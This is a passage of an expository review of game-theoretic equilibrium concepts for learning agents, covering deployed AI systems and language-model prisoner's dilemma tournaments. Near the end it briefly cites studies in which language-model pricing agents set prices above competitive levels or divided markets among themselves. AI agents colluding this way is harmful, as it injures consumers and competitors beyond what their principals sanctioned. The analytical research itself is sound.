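In most systems that learn in stochastic games, all the agents adjust their own policies as they observe states and rewards, rather than starting from a short list of styles. In a one-shot game, learners with low regret approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, even if their policies never settle. The obvious counterpart for stochastic games is a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, but Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2023 that even approximating one is PPAD-hard.

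Regret is also harder to define. If an agent had used a different policy, play would have visited different states, and the other agents would have learned from different experiences. The actual history does not show what they would then have done.

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) avoids this problem by changing only one action at a time. At each visit to a state, it compares the agent's current policy with a fixed alternative action, assuming all agents follow their current policies afterwards. The agent's regret is low if no single alternative action would have done much better than the agent's policies on average over all visits to that state.

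They prove that an agent can achieve this by keeping regret low in each state and accurately estimating the value of the current joint policy. Two standard kinds of algorithm do both under mild conditions. With a policy-gradient method that updates after each episode, average regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes.

The long-run frequencies of states and joint policies then approach a set that D'Andrea and Light call Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. They also prove that this set cannot be made smaller, because for every equilibrium in it, some learners that meet both requirements converge to that equilibrium.

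In one example, two players decide whether to make a costly investment that raises the chance of reaching a better state. In the poor state, each wants to invest only if the other invests with probability below 1/2. There are three stationary equilibria: only the first player invests, only the second invests, or each invests with probability 1/2. Learners may instead keep switching roles, with one investing with probability 2/3 while the other never invests. Each invests a third of the time on average, which matches none of the stationary equilibria.

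If the learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma see no previous moves, there is only one state, and the guarantee implies mutual defection. If the state includes the previous round, a pair of tit-for-tat policies also qualifies, because a player who defects once and then returns to tit for tat earns about 26.3 instead of 30. The condition applies only to states that keep occurring, so tit for tat qualifies even though it is not the best response after a defection. The guarantee therefore allows cooperation but does not determine whether learners will reach it.

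## Deployed AI agents and language models, 2020 to 2026

Whether learning agents cooperate also depends on how their developers built them. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models deployment as a game between developers, who all deploy their agents at the same time. Each developer's strategy is a learning algorithm σᵢ, which uses everything the agent has observed so far to choose its next action. A joint policy σ lists one algorithm per developer, and Vᵢ(σ) is the long-run reward that developer i's agent earns when these algorithms interact. This is a meta-game whose policies keep learning, and Clifton calls its Nash equilibria "learning equilibria".

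Clifton assumes that every agent wants exactly what its developer wants, to isolate the problems that remain between developers. The main problem is that the games their agents play can have a great many equilibria. In an infinitely repeated game, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if each agent gets at least what it could guarantee itself and the agents punish any deviation. Two developers can therefore each choose a policy that belongs to some equilibrium, but the two policies together may not form one.

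### Two fair agents that clash

Clifton's example is a repeated game in which each of two agents can yield or insist. If only agent 2 yields, agent 1 gets 5 and agent 2 gets −1. If only agent 1 yields, agent 1 gets −1.5 and agent 2 gets 2. Suppose also that each gets 0 if both yield and −5 if both insist.

One fair arrangement is to take turns, which gives agents 1 and 2 average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Another is to equalise their payoffs at about 0.89 each by having agent 1 yield in the first 12 of every 19 rounds and agent 2 in the other seven. Suppose each developer builds an agent that follows one of these schedules and insists forever once the other agent departs from it. Two agents with the same schedule are in equilibrium, because after departing from it agent 1 would get at most −1.5 a round and agent 2 at most −1.

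If developer 1 chooses turns and developer 2 chooses equal payoffs, both agents insist in the second round. Each treats the other's move as a departure, and both insist from then on. The long-run payoffs are:

| | Turns | Equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1.75, 0.5 | −5, −5 |
| Equal payoffs | −5, −5 | 0.89, 0.89 |

Both equilibria are strict, so each is a minimal CURB set, but the CURB condition does not help separately built agents reach the same one, because each developer chooses only its own half of a joint policy. Suppose each developer thinks the other is equally likely to choose either schedule. Developer 1 expects −1.63 from turns and −2.05 from equal payoffs, so it chooses turns. Developer 2 expects −2.25 from turns and −2.05 from equal payoffs, so it chooses equal payoffs, and both get −5.

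Beliefs can clash in the same way. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carried out the threat. It doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself, and it should give in if it thinks the chance is above 10 per cent. If the target puts the chance at 5 per cent but the threatener believes the target puts it at 20 per cent, the threatener commits, the target refuses and both suffer the worst outcome. In Clifton's model, this can't happen if both agents work from the same estimate.

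Clifton suggests that developers could jointly build a single agent, agree on a whole joint policy, or agree only on procedures for choosing equilibria and forming beliefs in high-stakes situations. Agreeing on every detail of both agents is close to building one agent, so the last option seems the most realistic for rivals. Testing one agent in isolation cannot establish whether it will be safe among other agents.

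### Planning for the worst response

A developer that doesn't control the other agents can work out how badly its policy might do against them. The usual method is to fix the policy, train the other agents until their policies stop changing, and record how well the fixed policy does. This overstates the policy's value if the other agents had several equally good responses and training happened to find one that favors the developer's policy.

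The tie game shows how large the error can be. If the row player commits to T with probability 1/2, L and R are equally good for the column player, but the row player gets 1 from L and 0 from R. A developer that trains one opponent may see that opponent play L and report a value of 1, although the policy guarantees only 0. If the row player commits to T with any probability above 1/2, L is the only best response and the guarantee is 1.

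Small mistakes by the column player can undo that guarantee. If the column player accepts a payoff up to ε below its best, the row player is guaranteed only 1 − ε/(2x − 1), or 0 if this is negative. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.99 for x = 1 but 0.5 for x = 0.51. A row player that plans for the worst should therefore always play T, although it is indifferent between T and B when both players move at once. In the three-policy game, the same calculation gives 1 − ε for both C and the even mix of A and B, so planning for the worst does not favour the strict equilibrium over the block.

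Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, trained policies for this worst case. If x₀ is the developer's policy and X(x₀) is the set of joint responses the others might settle on, they look for the x₀ that maximises

min { u₀(x₀, x) : x in X(x₀) }.

They take X(x₀) to be the set of approximate coarse correlated equilibria of the game that x₀ creates among the other agents. They show that this set also covers agents that optimise imperfectly or have slightly different objectives from those the developer expects.

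Finding the worst equilibrium in the set is NP-hard in general, but Zhao and colleagues prove that an approximate search is fast in smooth games. In these games, if each player i has cost cᵢ and C measures the total, there are numbers λ and μ such that any two joint policies x and x* satisfy

Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(x*) + μC(x).

The ratio ρ = λ/(1 − μ) limits how much worse than the optimum an equilibrium can be. If a related condition holds when the agents all try to harm the developer, the search finds an equilibrium that does at least 1/ρ of the greatest possible harm, minus a small error. This fraction is 40 per cent in congestion games where delays grow linearly with traffic, so if the search finds a harm of 10, the greatest possible harm is at most about 25. Without such a theorem, the developer knows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst response found.

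For larger games, Zhao and colleagues replaced the proven search with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained each other agent i on the reward (wᵢuᵢ − u₀)/(1 + wᵢ), which combines its own payoff with harm to the developer, and adjusted the weight wᵢ to control how much of its own payoff the agent gave up. They then tested the resulting policies in a random four-player game, against agents whose aims differed from those assumed in training:

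| Agents used in training | Score against the expected agents | Against strongly hostile agents | Against strongly risk-averse agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected agents | 104 | −232 | 352 |
| Strongly hostile agents | 131 | −47 | 290 |
| Worst responses found | 221 | −53 | 481 |

Training against the worst responses did well in every column, but the results were noisy. The figure of 221 has a reported error of 81, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the best ten of 20 runs for each method.

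Zhao and colleagues also trained a robust tax policy for a simulated economy whose taxpayers were learning agents. With the expected taxpayers, it reached a welfare score of 375, 15 per cent higher than without taxes. An earlier learned policy, the AI Economist, scored 386 with the same taxpayers. When the taxpayers were more risk-averse, the AI Economist scored only 123 and the robust policy scored 164. A standard tax formula scored 189 with the more risk-averse taxpayers, so Zhao and colleagues' own table does not support their claim to match the best method on every type of taxpayer.

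The method evaluates a policy against a set of responses, but that set contains only approximate equilibria. The set is not closed under best responses, so it can omit joint policies that agents pass through while still adapting.

### Responding to a model of the others

Agents rarely know each other's policies, so they respond to their own predictions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study where this leads, starting from the subjective equilibrium that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. Policies and predictions form a subjective Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

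- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own predictions.
- Each agent's predictions match what actually happens when everyone follows their policies.

Players can't learn from experience that a prediction is wrong if it concerns a move nobody makes. In the tie game, suppose the players are at (B,L), where the column player gets 0, and the column player wrongly believes that playing R would give it −1. It never tries R, so it never sees evidence against this belief. (B,L) is therefore a subjective equilibrium, but not a Nash equilibrium, because the column player would get 1 by switching to R.

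The column player could not stay there if it knew its own payoffs. Choosing L and R at random would secure it an average of 1/2 whatever the row player did, so no belief about the row player would justify accepting 0 forever. Kalai and Lehrer showed more generally that in repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see every move, each subjective equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this result fails when agents must also learn their rewards, as most trained agents do.

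Kalai and Lehrer also proved that agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium in such repeated games if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do. This condition is hard to meet because adding a policy to one agent's beliefs can change that agent's best policy, which the other agents' beliefs must then include.

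Meulemans and colleagues let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. The beliefs behind a CURB set don't allow this, because they assign the same probabilities to the others' choices whatever the player does. Under any such belief, defection is the only best response in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent facing a copy of itself might instead believe that the copy will cooperate if and only if the agent does, which makes cooperation the better choice. If both agents reason this way, both cooperate, and what they observe is consistent with their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call this a subjective embedded equilibrium.

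Decision theorists have long disputed whether such reasoning is rational. Causal decision theory recommends defection, because one agent's choice does not affect the other's and defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other chooses, whereas evidential decision theory recommends cooperation, because an agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Classical game theory follows the causal view by holding the other agents' policies fixed when testing a deviation.

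Agents can also reach this kind of cooperation by learning. In one example, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Let m be the initial probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far against a defector. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

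α / (α + (1 − α)m).

The agents switch to cooperation when this passes one half, which for α = 0.2 happens once m falls below 1/4. If m never falls that far, they defect forever, so the same payoffs can lead to cooperation or defection, depending on the agents' initial beliefs.

The example works only if both agents break ties in the same fixed way. If a tie led one to cooperate and the other to defect, each would conclude that the other was not a copy. The solution concept itself allows any best response, as Nash equilibrium does.

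Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all agents share one account of how their policies are related. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium can. Both concepts are conditions on single joint policies and the beliefs that support them, so the work does not compute a stable set. It shows, though, that a payoff table may not be enough to find one. For example, two copies of the same model might sustain cooperation that two differently trained models with identical payoffs would not. The theorems concern idealised agents, and it is an open question how closely deployed language models resemble them.

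### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into populations that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the previous section's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models made almost 32,000 decisions over seven tournaments. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of twelve policies. Ten of the policies were standard programs such as tit for tat, and the other two were models from Google and OpenAI. The seventh tournament had four copies each of three companies' models, a random player and a Bayesian program that estimates its opponent's policy.

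Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player met every other. After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability, which the models were told. Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each policy's numbers by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result, and adjusted the total back to its original size. The outcomes were:

| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Policies left | Most common at the end |
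|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 8 of 12 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6), grim (5) |
| The same | 25% | 12 of 12 | Tit for tat (3) |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 10 of 12 | Bayesian (7) |
| The same | 25% | 12 of 12 | None, two copies of each |
| The same | 75% | 2 of 12 | Gemini (16), suspicious tit for tat (8) |
| The same, with a random player added each phase | 10% | 9 of 12 | Bayesian (4), generous tit for tat (4) |
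| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 4 of 5 | Bayesian (6), Gemini (6) |

No population settled on a single policy. This is weak evidence that the surviving policies formed stable sets, because there were only five phases and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions once. Rounding also made small groups less likely to change size. Before the final adjustment, a policy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third, or 13 per cent below it to lose one. The population that did not change may therefore have been stable partly because of the rounding rule.

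The clearest result came from the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Two players who punish defection permanently can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, and here it was 1/4. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves and came to make up most of the population. OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves but had died out by the third phase.

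Payne and Alloui-Cros measure stability by how much the population changes between phases, but we can apply the CURB test to a simplified version of this tournament. If we treat Gemini as always defecting, the row player's expected totals are:

| | Always defect | Suspicious tit for tat | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
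| Tit for tat | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4 |

The two surviving policies tie completely, so neither would displace the other. At exactly this chance of a match ending, tit for tat happens to tie with them against suspicious tit for tat, so the only CURB set includes tit for tat as well as the two survivors. If matches were slightly more likely to end, tit for tat would drop out, and the minimal CURB set would consist of the two survivors.

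When matches lasted longer, many of the surviving programs cooperated with each other in every round, so they tied. The tournaments could not show whether retaliation would then disappear through drift because, apart from the random player, no new policy could enter and no extinct one could return.

The Bayesian program is a simple case of an agent that responds to its own model of the others. It assumes that each opponent uses one of four strategies (tit for tat, grim, always cooperate or always defect) and plays the best response to the most likely one. It cannot tell tit for tat from grim until someone defects, and most of its actual opponents used other strategies. Yet it was the most common policy, or tied for most common, in three of the seven tournaments. Its success suggests that an agent can do well with a wrong model if the model leads it to the right move in the situations that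 arise.

The language models' written reasons often mention the likely length of the match and the opponent's type. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the models reason strategically, and Gemini's drop in cooperation from 85 to 2.2 per cent of moves fits that view. Developers have since replaced all five models with much more capable ones, so these cooperation rates are mainly of historical interest.

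The payoff table in *CoopEval*, discussed in the first section, is closer to the data that a CURB or α-Rank analysis needs. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which pricing agents built on language models arrived at prices above the competitive level or divided markets among themselves. These results suggest that the agents reached a lasting pattern, but a set-valued analysis would also have to check which policy changes could break it.

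### Performance after deployment

Trivedi and colleagues argue that once other agents adapt to a system, its performance is a property of the equilibrium of the whole group. Developers usually train and test a system on data that does not react to it, but after deployment people change their habits, organisations change their rules, and rival systems are retrained. The more a system exploits a regularity in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference in performance the train–test–deploy gap.

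The tie game is a small example of this gap. In a test against a column player that always plays L, the row policies T and B both score 1. Once the column player adapts, T still scores 1 but B scores 0. More testing against the fixed player would not have revealed this difference.

Trivedi and colleagues argue against relying on predictions of how others will adapt, because no past data shows how people and programs respond to a system that has never existed, a forecast can itself change behaviour, and there are too many possible combinations to model. These objections are strongest against predicting one exact response. A developer that plans for a set of responses needs to know less, although it must still decide which responses to include.

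Another objection is that competition will favour cooperative systems without any special design. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this can happen when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour. They doubt that deployed AI systems meet these conditions, since many interactions are anonymous and a developer can retrain a system or release it under another name. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments had repeated matches and a full record of the opponent's moves, but cooperation still collapsed when the matches became short.

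Trivedi and colleagues therefore want evaluations in which the other agents adapt strategically to the system under test. They also ask evaluators to name their equilibrium concept, because different concepts measure different things. The worst-case training of Zhao and colleagues meets both requests, at least in simulation.

Calling performance an equilibrium property is too narrow if the agents never settle, and Trivedi and colleagues themselves note that social dynamics need not reach an equilibrium. In the cycle of the three-policy game, a system scores either 2 or 0 at any moment and averages 1. Reporting only one of these numbers could make the same system look excellent, useless or mediocre, so an evaluator should report the range over the block as well as the average.
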